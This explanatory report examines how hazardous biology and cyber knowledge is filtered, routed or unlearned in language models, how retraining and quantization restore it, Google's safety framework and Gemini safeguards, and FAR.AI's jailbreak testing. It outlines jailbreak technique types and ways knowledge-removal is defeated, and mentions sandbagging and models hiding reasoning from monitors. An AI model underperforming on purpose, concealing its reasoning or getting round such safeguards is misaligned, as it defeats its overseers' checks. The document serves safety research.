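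The researchers also trained the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the hazard. This quickly undid representation rerouting, the method that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, but the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. The comparison comes close to a direct test of the gold standard, since the filtered model never had the knowledge. The rerouted model regained its knowledge without training on anything about the subject, so the knowledge must have remained in its weights.

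O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be harder to obtain, because even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble. But nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

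Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Rerouting prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of defences stopped an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it directly, which limits how much the model adds.

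Training the models on documents containing false biology as well brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

Filtering may not suit every kind of harm. Two other groups filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes less resistant to certain attacks than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can withhold precise facts because a model learns them from a small share of its documents, whereas tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to attempt a harmful request don't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering may work poorly against cyber attacks, where much of the danger lies in general programming skill, though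 they did not test this.

It is also unclear how the result would carry over to a model like Gemini. The models in the study were small, had no training as chat assistants, and got only half of the original WMDP biology questions right. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the related science that the filter leaves in.

### Confining the knowledge to one part of the network

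Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to cope with imperfect labels. In ordinary training, the computer calculates after each batch of text how every weight should change to reduce the error. These calculated changes are the gradients. Gradient routing controls where they go:

1. Before training, the developer sets aside a region of the network for the dangerous knowledge and labels some of the training data as dangerous.
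2. When the model trains on a labelled text, the changes go only to the weights in that region. The rest of the training data updates the network as usual.
3. After training, the developer deletes the region.

Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when dangerous texts have not been labelled. A filter misses these texts, so the model learns from them like any others. In gradient routing, the region set aside has already begun to specialize in the subject and helps to predict them, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. Shah and colleagues describe the knowledge as being "absorbed" by the region. They report that the technique beats filtering in simple domains when some labels are wrong, but not too many, and that it is still unknown how much it harms a model's general capabilities.

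Like filtering, gradient routing has to be used during the model's initial training, so a developer who discovers a new danger in a finished model would have to train another one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way around this for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. The developer would move the hazardous knowledge into particular experts and then remove them. SEUF, an earlier method for such models, finds the experts most active on the unwanted subject and edits only those.

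### Editing a finished model

Unlearning methods start from a model that already has the knowledge. The best-known one for hazardous knowledge is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP questions. It uses a frozen copy of the original model and two collections of text, one on the hazardous subject and one harmless. For biology, the hazardous collection consisted of research papers related to the questions, and for cybersecurity it consisted of material from the code-sharing site GitHub. The harmless collection came from Wikipedia. The loss has a part for each collection:

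$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big[\lVert M(x_f)-c\,u\rVert_2^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\lVert M(x_r)-M_0(x_r)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

M stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model being edited, and M₀ for those of the frozen copy. The text x_f comes from the hazardous collection and x_r from the harmless one. The vector u is a random direction fixed throughout training, and c sets how far the activations should move in that direction.

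The first part, the forget loss, is small when every hazardous text produces nearly the same meaningless activations, so that the later layers receive no useful information. The second part, the retain loss, penalizes changes in how the model processes harmless text and is weighted by α. The researchers found that adjusting only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, which keeps the compute low enough to use the method on large models.

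In an earlier version of the work, called CUT, the forget loss trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent ignorance. To find this direction, the researchers gave the frozen model one sentence calling it a novice in a subject such as penetration testing (probing a computer system for weaknesses) and another calling it an expert, then took the difference between the two sets of activations. RMU uses a random direction instead, which is simpler and does not require the developer to choose keywords such as "penetration testing".

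Li and colleagues reported the following scores for CUT and three older unlearning methods. All the columns except the last give the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would yield 25%:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
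| with SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| with SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| with CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| with CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

The older methods damaged general abilities more than CUT did and still left much of the hazardous knowledge accessible. CUT brought both hazardous-knowledge scores close to chance. Zephyr lost little general ability, and the larger Yi model lost somewhat more. Li and colleagues also report that RMU greatly lowered scores on the hazardous questions while leaving general capabilities mostly intact.

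Damage to neighbouring subjects does not show up in the averages. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college-level biology and computer science after the CUT edit, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability.

The low scores may also mean that an edited model has lost the ability to process the biology questions normally, rather than just the knowledge to answer them. A model that knew nothing about the subject could still score well above 30% by exploiting the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found in the questions, but the edited model scores 29%. Such a loss would fit a method that scrambles activations.

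### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in the edited model in two ways. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct answers from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. In the CUT version of the paper, they took this as a sign that the method did more than mask the information. They also ran the automated attack GCG on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG jailbroke the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

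Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain why such tests are too weak. A probe can find only what shows up in the activations, and RMU is designed to scramble those, so the knowledge may remain in the weights undetected. A failed attack is also weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another attack may succeed. People have extracted hazardous information from RMU models with hand-crafted jailbreaks.

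Their own criterion for removal is strict. Take a question nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the edited weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from those of a model that had originally learned the other year. In symbols:

$$I(U(\theta),\,Y)=0$$

Here Y is the true answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning process. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the edited weights reveal about the answer. It is zero only if someone with unlimited access to the weights could do no better than guess.

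Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and divide them into five groups of 157. They make the model unlearn all five groups, then retrain it on four and test it on the fifth. Retraining on four groups can't teach the model the facts in the fifth, so if the model answers correctly, those facts were still in its weights and the retraining only made them accessible again.

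They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, reversing the usual training on the unwanted text while training normally on other text, and teaching the model wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%. The facts came from a list of historical dates, MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For every method, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

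The share of facts recovered is somewhat lower than 88%, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. A developer could also presumably destroy more knowledge by accepting more damage to the model's other abilities. Even with these caveats, the claim that these methods remove knowledge while leaving the model useful does not hold. The experiment also takes fairly little retraining, since the attacker uses only 628 facts.

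Deeb and Roger also invented people with random birthdays, trained the model on those birthdays in an extra round of training, and then tried to make it unlearn them. Their results suggest that knowledge planted in this way is easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training. Studies that test unlearning on planted facts may therefore overestimate how well it would remove knowledge of virology.

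Some unlearning methods fail even without retraining. Lynch and colleagues (2024) examined a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books. According to Deeb and Roger, Lynch's team recovered information from it in several ways, including simply changing the format of the questions.

### Knowledge that returns by rounding

Developers often quantize a model to reduce the memory it needs, rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. They tested six variants of two common unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the variants that also protect general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantization to 4 bits per weight,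 they retained 83%.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. Quantization replaces a weight w by the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 0.8 and N is 4, the step is 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values would round to 0.3, so the compressed model would have the same weight as it would without unlearning. With 8 bits, the step would be 0.00625, and the two values would remain distinct.

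Unlearning changes the weights so little because developers want to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was at most 0.00001 in the three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, compared with a peak of 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama 3 8B. Larger adjustments would survive the rounding better but do more damage to other abilities, so Zhang and colleagues tried a higher rate only on the parts of the network that mattered most for the unwanted text. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

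The news articles and novels are not hazardous, and the models had learned them in an extra round of training. Deeb and Roger suggest that knowledge learned this way is easier to unlearn. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) extends the finding to multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, where existing methods also failed under 4-bit compression. Its own method, MANSU, first locates the circuits that produce the unwanted answers. The paper presents MANSU as better than the alternatives by the paper's measures, but not as a complete solution.

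A company that keeps its weights private could run into this problem without any attacker if it compresses a model after unlearning to make it cheaper to run. It would have to test the version that customers use.

### What these failures mean for a private model

Li and colleagues had excluded later fine-tuning from the attacks they claimed unlearning could withstand. They reasoned that a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning last, just before deployment. If a customer fine-tunes the model on hazardous material through the company's service, the company can then remove that knowledge too. This answers much of the criticism where the company controls every step, though it would have to edit each customer's model separately and check each one for side effects.

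The order of unlearning and fine-tuning matters even when customers mean no harm. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* cites Doshi and Stickland (2024), who found that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restores the knowledge that unlearning methods had removed. A hospital that fine-tuned an edited model on its own documents could unknowingly restore the virology knowledge that had been removed.

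Shah and colleagues knew of the results by Deeb and Roger and by Lynch and colleagues, and said it was contested whether any of these methods truly remove knowledge. They still thought the methods suppress capabilities enough to help protect models whose weights are private. The evidence supports this modest claim. RMU resists many automated attacks, and an attacker without the weights cannot simply retrain the model. But hand-crafted jailbreaks have worked against RMU through prompts alone, so a developer cannot rely on it even when the weights are private.

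Distillation can produce a model whose weights never held the knowledge, even when the developer starts from a model that has it. The developer trains a new model to imitate the old one, using only filtered data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) tested this method and, according to O'Brien and colleagues, achieved robust suppression in models of up to 500 million weights. The attacks used to test the suppression ran for no more than 500 steps, so the evidence is weaker than for filtering. Training a new model also costs far more than editing an old one.

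### Dual use and the two-version model

As these methods become more effective, they also withhold more from people with good reasons to ask, such as network defenders who need to know how attackers break in. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing dual-use knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, particularly in cybersecurity, and the lower scores in virology and computer security show that useful knowledge is lost.

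Like Shah and colleagues, Li and colleagues proposed a reduced version of a model for the public and a full one for approved users, such as red-teamers, security professionals and virologists. This works well for researchers at established institutions, whose identity and purpose a developer can check. A student or an independent security researcher may find it harder to qualify, and vetting would be more cumbersome in cybersecurity, where legitimate users are numerous and often work outside large organisations. Someone could also steal the full version's weights, which would make the suppression in the public version irrelevant.

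The work needed to produce a second version depends on the method. With RMU, the developer only has to keep the original model. With gradient routing, a single training run could in principle yield both versions, one with the special region and one without it. Filtering takes the most work, because the developer would have to train another model or teach the filtered one the missing material.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper solution for filtered models: giving trusted users access to a database of the withheld information. The model could then use that information in its prompt, an ability that is a weakness when an attacker supplies the text. However, their experiment used questions that a layperson could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so it does not show that a model without any background in a field could help an expert with a difficult research problem.

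Shah and colleagues also describe an option that leaves the capability in the model. The developer makes the full model widely available and checks a user's permission only when a request involves the dangerous capability. More people would keep the benefits, but the protection would depend on recognising those requests, including disguised ones.

Google does not appear to have stated publicly that it removed or suppressed hazardous knowledge in a Gemini model. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pre-training data, citing documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and a report on Google's open Gemma models. None of these documents gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked. Google's October 2026 admission about its newest model's biological and cyber capabilities is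 consistent with the model still having hazardous knowledge.

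## Which safeguards does Google report for Gemini, and what triggers them?

Google reports protecting Gemini with refusal training, filters on users' messages, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and limits on who may use its most capable model. Its Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had reached none, but applied safeguards as a precaution. In October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching two misuse CCLs.

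### What the framework requires

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework defines the CBRN threshold as "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The reference scenarios are attacks the company's analysts have worked out beforehand. The cyber threshold requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm at severe scale. Version 3.0 had the same definitions.

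When a model reaches one of these levels, the company has to develop safeguards aimed at that capability. The framework's examples are refusal training, monitoring, action against accounts, detecting and patching jailbreaks, checking users' identities, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. Capability suppression is not among the examples, but the framework does not exclude it.

When Google estimates the remaining risk, it may consider the size of the release, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, and what would happen if someone got around the safeguards. A small private release can therefore go ahead with weaker protection than a public one. Google may revise its assessment if incidents occur after release, and any material change to a safety case goes back to an internal governance body for review.

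The two versions give different examples of good test results. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind suggested that refusal rates and jailbreak resistance could show that the risk was substantially lower than it would be without safeguards. In version 3.1, these measures should imply that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards at all. A model that blocks nine jailbreaks out of ten might meet the first description but not the second, since a persistent attacker would keep trying until one worked. Under both versions, the final standard is an "acceptable level" of risk, as judged by Google.

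These rules cover external release. Google may keep developing a model that has reached a misuse CCL without first showing that its safeguards against misuse are adequate. Version 3.1 also allows Google to use such a model internally without showing this. The company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to guard against misuse by its own staff.

The model weights need separate protection against theft. Version 3.1 recommends security level 2+ for every misuse CCL, which may include dedicated teams for insider threats, isolated environments for processing untrusted material, and red teams that imitate well-resourced attackers. Google DeepMind does not recommend a higher level for CBRN because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning does not account for the possibility that a more capable group steals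 the weights and passes them on.

Alert thresholds apply before a model reaches a CCL. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works out how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. Under version 3.1, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the CCL is distant. Moving the threshold makes sense when a test has become too easy to be informative, but it means an alert doesn't always lead to a new safeguard.

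### The first alerts and a new test

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the first models to reach the cyber alert threshold were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more computation on hard problems. Deep Think was also the first to reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL itself. It concluded after further analysis that the model had not, but the report gives no details of that analysis.

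Google's rules include a safety margin for errors in the company's threat models and tests. If Google can't tell from the evidence whether a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) carries the date 1 August. Version 3.0 of the framework followed seven weeks later, and Google changed what its assessments were meant to measure. Previously they had focused mainly on what a model could do. The new ones estimate how much additional harm the model can be expected to cause in the real world. Google publishes no formula, but the general idea of additional expected harm is:

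$$\Delta H=\sum_s\big(p_s^{\text{with}}-p_s^{\text{without}}\big)\,h_s$$

Here s is an attack scenario, h is the harm if the attack succeeds, and the two values of p are the probabilities of success with and without the model. If an attack would kill 100,000 people and a model raises its yearly probability by one in 10,000, the additional expected harm is ten deaths a year. Even extensive virology knowledge in a model adds nothing to this sum if attackers could find the same facts as easily on the web or would fail at a later step anyway.

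Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, although its knowledge of biology seems to have been at least as good as Deep Think's. Google found significant improvements on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, with a notable gain over Deep Think on planning gene cloning. Scores on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments did not change significantly. The new method is therefore the most likely reason the alert disappeared.

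There is a good case for the change, because exam scores are a poor measure of danger. But the new measure is much harder to check. Google calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because historical and experimental data are so scarce, and the report gives no numerical CBRN alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it Gemini 3 Pro was. Revising a test shortly after a model triggers an alert also invites suspicion, even if the revision is an improvement. The cyber alert is easier to compare before and after the change, since Gemini 3 Pro triggered it under the new method too.

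### Biological and chemical knowledge in Gemini 3 Pro

Google drew on several kinds of evidence for its CBRN judgment. It gave the model multiple-choice questions, as well as open questions covering different attackers, equipment and intended harms. Experts also worked through attack scenarios stage by stage. For each stage, they had a summary of what someone could find using only the internet, and they tried to get more useful information from the model.

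The answers were mostly accurate but contained little new information and lacked the detail that someone with low or medium resources would need. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the main benefit was time saved in gathering public information. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was on the web. External testers thought Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them.

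These written tests can't show whether a person could carry out the laboratory work, much of which people learn through practice. Google therefore also considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Novices attempted laboratory work related to a biological threat. Some could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the others had only the internet. Google called the results a useful signal but gave no figures.

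The trial is probably the one Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, judging by the similar design. Their trial had 153 participants. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. If the two groups were about the same size, these percentages represent four and five people.

This result is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to about six in favour of the group with models. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate, and a trial this size might well not have detected it.

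The trial also doesn't settle how much a model could help someone with training, the kind of person Google's external testers expected to benefit. Google used the results to help judge Gemini 3 Pro, which was already newer than the Gemini model in the trial. Argon is newer still, so the results are at most a starting point for judging it.

### Cyber attacks and Gemini 3 Pro

Google's cyber assessment starts by estimating what an attack costs. Its analysts studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on infrastructure. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and asked one or two experts per attack to estimate what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate.

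Gemini 3 Pro then attempted practical challenges with a command line, programming tools and web search. Each challenge in an older set of 50 tests one difficult step, such as writing code that exploits a known vulnerability. The model solved 11 of the set's 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but the experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. This result put the model above the alert threshold.

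The scoring is generous, as it should be in a test for danger. The model got up to 75 attempts at a challenge and needed to succeed only once. If it had a 3% chance on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the challenge at least once would be:

$$1-(1-0.03)^{75}\approx 0.90$$

Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools and longer step limits than earlier models, so some of the improvement from six to 11 may come from the test conditions.

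A newer set of 13 challenges simulates whole attacks. For example, the model must explore a network, break into one machine and use it to reach another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. But the CCL concerns how much a model helps an attacker, and a human attacker can do the parts that the model cannot. A tool that solves 11 of 12 hard steps may save an attacker a great deal of work even if it never completes an attack alone. This result is therefore strong evidence about autonomous attacks but weaker evidence about assistance. Google's experts reviewed the results before the company decided, and external testers also found that the model struggled with hard tasks.

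The third misuse CCL, harmful manipulation, covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google recruited 610 people and tested how much conversations with the model influenced them, compared with flashcards of common arguments. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did, but the newer model was not significantly more influential than the older one. Google found the results were far below the alert threshold.

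### Could refusals have hidden a capability?

Shah and colleagues wanted evaluators to test models without the safeguards that suppress their capabilities. Google does not say in the Gemini 3 Pro report whether its testers did this. The omission matters most for the CBRN tests, in which the model's answers were accurate but short on detail. Google trains and filters Gemini to withhold concrete help with an attack while allowing abstract or generic answers, so the missing detail could be due to either the safeguards or a lack of detailed knowledge.

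The problem is probably smaller for cyber attacks, because a model that refused hacking tasks could hardly have solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. Google also inspected samples of transcripts in every domain for spurious failures. This should have revealed outright refusals, though a refusal in the form of a vague answer would be harder to recognise.

A model might also underperform on purpose because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Google ran automatic checks for this in every domain and found no examples. Researchers also read transcripts by hand in two other areas, AI research and misalignment, where Gemini 3 Pro sometimes remarked that it was in an artificial environment. thezvi, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, reports that Argon recognises tests much more often and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its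 results.

### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro again reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical capability level (CCL), and Google kept its safeguards in place, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind listed only Gemini 3 Pro under the full safety reports on its website and referred readers to its model cards for summaries.

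The framework permits lighter checks for later models. Google must fully assess a new frontier model before its first external release. Under version 3.1 of the framework, a later version of the model needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the earlier model safe. Google may also use a quick check of changes in capability for models below the frontier. These rules could cover much of the Flash line, Google's faster and cheaper models, but the public must rely on Google's judgment of which improvements matter.

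Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, was a larger step. thezvi considers it much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in essentially every way. Google's main CBRN and cyber findings since Deep Think are as follows:

| Model | CBRN | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert threshold reached; Google at first could not rule out the CCL, then did | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
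| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert threshold not reached under the new method | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Google cannot rule out that the model approaches the CCL for biological information | Google cannot rule out that the model approaches the CCL |

The findings for Argon apply to what Google calls "the unmitigated model", meaning the model before any safeguards. The word "approaching" is harder to interpret. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it has to add matching safeguards, but a model approaching one might only have reached an alert threshold. thezvi, who read the longer report, found its table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". Google did say that it had added safeguards because of Argon's greater capabilities.

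### What Google discloses about the safeguards

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google says the safeguards "may include" filters that guide the model's response to certain queries, fine-tuning that aligns its answers with safety guidelines, and processing of users' inputs. This wording leaves unclear which of these a given version has. Google does not mention unlearning or any other form of capability suppression.

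An answer breaks the rules if it gives concrete help with an attack, but it is acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. The model may therefore analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and explain defensive programming. It may also answer general questions about hacking that have no particular target, as long as the information is easy to find online.

This rule limits over-refusal and would let students and network defenders ask most of what they need to know. It also permits much of the help that Google's CBRN tests found, which was mainly saving users time by collecting public information. Google judged this help too small to cause severe harm. If a later model became much better at assembling harmless pieces of information into a plan, Google would need to reconsider the rule.

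Internal and external red teams continually test the safeguards. They look for jailbreaks that work on a single request and for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. Google uses the results to improve its safeguards, and believes the ones against cyber attacks "substantially reduce the risk posed". For Gemini 3 Pro, it reports no attack success rate, no measure of how long the red teams took to bypass the safeguards, and no rate of over-refusal. Since the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL), the framework did not require a safety case, and Google could approve the release without showing that the refusals would withstand jailbreaks.

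Critics had already complained about how little Google published. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published the safety report weeks after the model and that an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". thezvi, in *Gemini 3*, saw no severe safety problem in the model but complained that Google withheld key information from its safety report or made it hard to understand. thezvi also objected that Google did not name its external testers, who could otherwise have confirmed its account.

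Google published far more about Argon, including a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on misuse safeguards that covers which harmful requests the safeguards catch and how well they resist jailbreaks, and assesses each separately for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological harm. The Gemini 3 Pro report lacked this kind of evidence. Even so, thezvi often could not tell what the scores meant and found the description of the safeguards vague, which he attributed to trade secrets. In the model card, Google says only that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds".

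The training methods for Argon include data filtering, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning, but thezvi does not specify what Google filtered out. Companies filter training data for many reasons, including to remove poor-quality data and illegal images, so the mention of filtering does not show that Google tried to keep dangerous biology out of the model.

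*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article on the Italian technology news site Punto Informatico, adds that in Google's internal tests the model refused requests to write attack code or make biological weapons, and that its safeguards blocked more CBRN prompts than earlier models' safeguards did. It also reports that 0.7% of prompt injections succeeded, a figure that cannot be used as a jailbreak rate.

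### Detectors inside and around Argon

Much of Argon's protection works while the model is in use. thezvi reports that Google lists language models prompted to look for misuse, classifiers that compare numerical representations of text, and simple pattern searches, including YARA rules, which security analysts use to recognise malicious software. The list also includes monitors that check the model's written reasoning and "introspection probes" that examine its activations. After release, Google looks for signs of deliberate misuse and can act against the accounts involved.

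A probe is a small classifier like the one that Zou and colleagues trained to recognise harmful answers. In its simplest form it computes:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model for one fragment of text. The developer learns the weights w and the constant b from conversations that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. The function σ turns the result into an estimated probability of misuse, between 0 and 1. The model already computes h to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole conversation again.

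Google DeepMind's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is about such detectors, which are difficult to use in a product. A conversation may contain 100,000 fragments of text, of which only 100 are harmful. If the developer averages the scores, those 100 barely change the result. If the developer takes the highest score instead, a single mistake can cause a harmless conversation to be flagged. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector wrongly flags 1,000 of every million harmless conversations. One remedy is to run the probe, which uses little compute, on everything and send only the suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate classifier.

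Punto Informatico describes the protection against jailbreaks as three layers that work in real time. The first analyses the request together with the earlier conversation. The second uses internal components, presumably the probes, to look for dangerous inputs that seem harmless. The third follows the model's reasoning and interrupts the conversation if it becomes problematic. The layers may miss the same dangerous requests, since a request whose text looks harmless may also lead to reasoning that looks harmless.

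The third layer also depends on the model's written reasoning showing what it is really doing. Google avoids training Argon directly against the monitors that read this reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide the signs of a behaviour instead of changing it. This limits refusal training, since training the model on everything the monitor catches could make the monitor less useful.

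Google also restricted access at first. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Argon went first to vetted cyber defenders through the Fairwind Programme, while Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. This resembles the vetting that Shah and colleagues proposed, and it gave defenders a chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could use the same model. The restriction lasted about two weeks. Punto Informatico reports that by mid-October Google had opened Argon to paying subscribers and developers worldwide and had expanded the Fairwind Programme.

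## How have Gemini's safeguards been broken?

Outside testers have repeatedly got Gemini to answer requests about weapons and cyber attacks that it refuses when asked plainly. The best evidence is a July 2026 comparison of four companies' models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI's random search found reusable jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average cost of about $278, though none in biology. Gemini seems to have become more resistant since version 2.5, but in November 2026 a new Gemini model was still jailbroken more often than competing OpenAI models. Few of the tests checked whether the dangerous answers were correct.

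### Four models under the same attacks

For its technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The attacks drew on 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it inside a story. Another 21 support the request, for example with a false claim of authority. A further 17 change the request's form, for example by encoding the text, and the remaining six are follow-up messages sent after the model's first answer. Each attack used one technique from the first group and a selection from the others.

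More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the researchers tested a sample. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers reworked published techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. A successful attack therefore suggests a weakness against a type of trick, which blocking a single prompt would not fix.

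The attacks had to work on a set of 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber attacks. Half ask for specialised technical information with little legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but openly state a harmful aim. The experts disagreed more about the requests on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have industrial uses.

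When the researchers asked Gemini to classify the 360 requests, it labelled every one as harmful or declined to classify it. Its failures under attack therefore don't come from an inability to recognise the plain requests as harmful.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model. Timm and colleagues instead used three rounds, and judged each domain separately:

1. They tried all the attacks on eight requests per domain. An attack went through if it worked on at least four.
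2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests from the same domain, and again required success on half.
3. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

This threshold excludes lucky successes. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can insert one dangerous question after another and expect answers to most of them, which helps with a long project such as making a weapon.

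### How reliable was the grading?

Three automatic graders, all using OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer on how fully the model had complied, whether the answer addressed the original request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The automatic graders' verdicts matched theirs 89% of the time after a second look at the disputed cases. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the graders counted 4.6% of failed attacks as successes and missed 24.7% of real successes.

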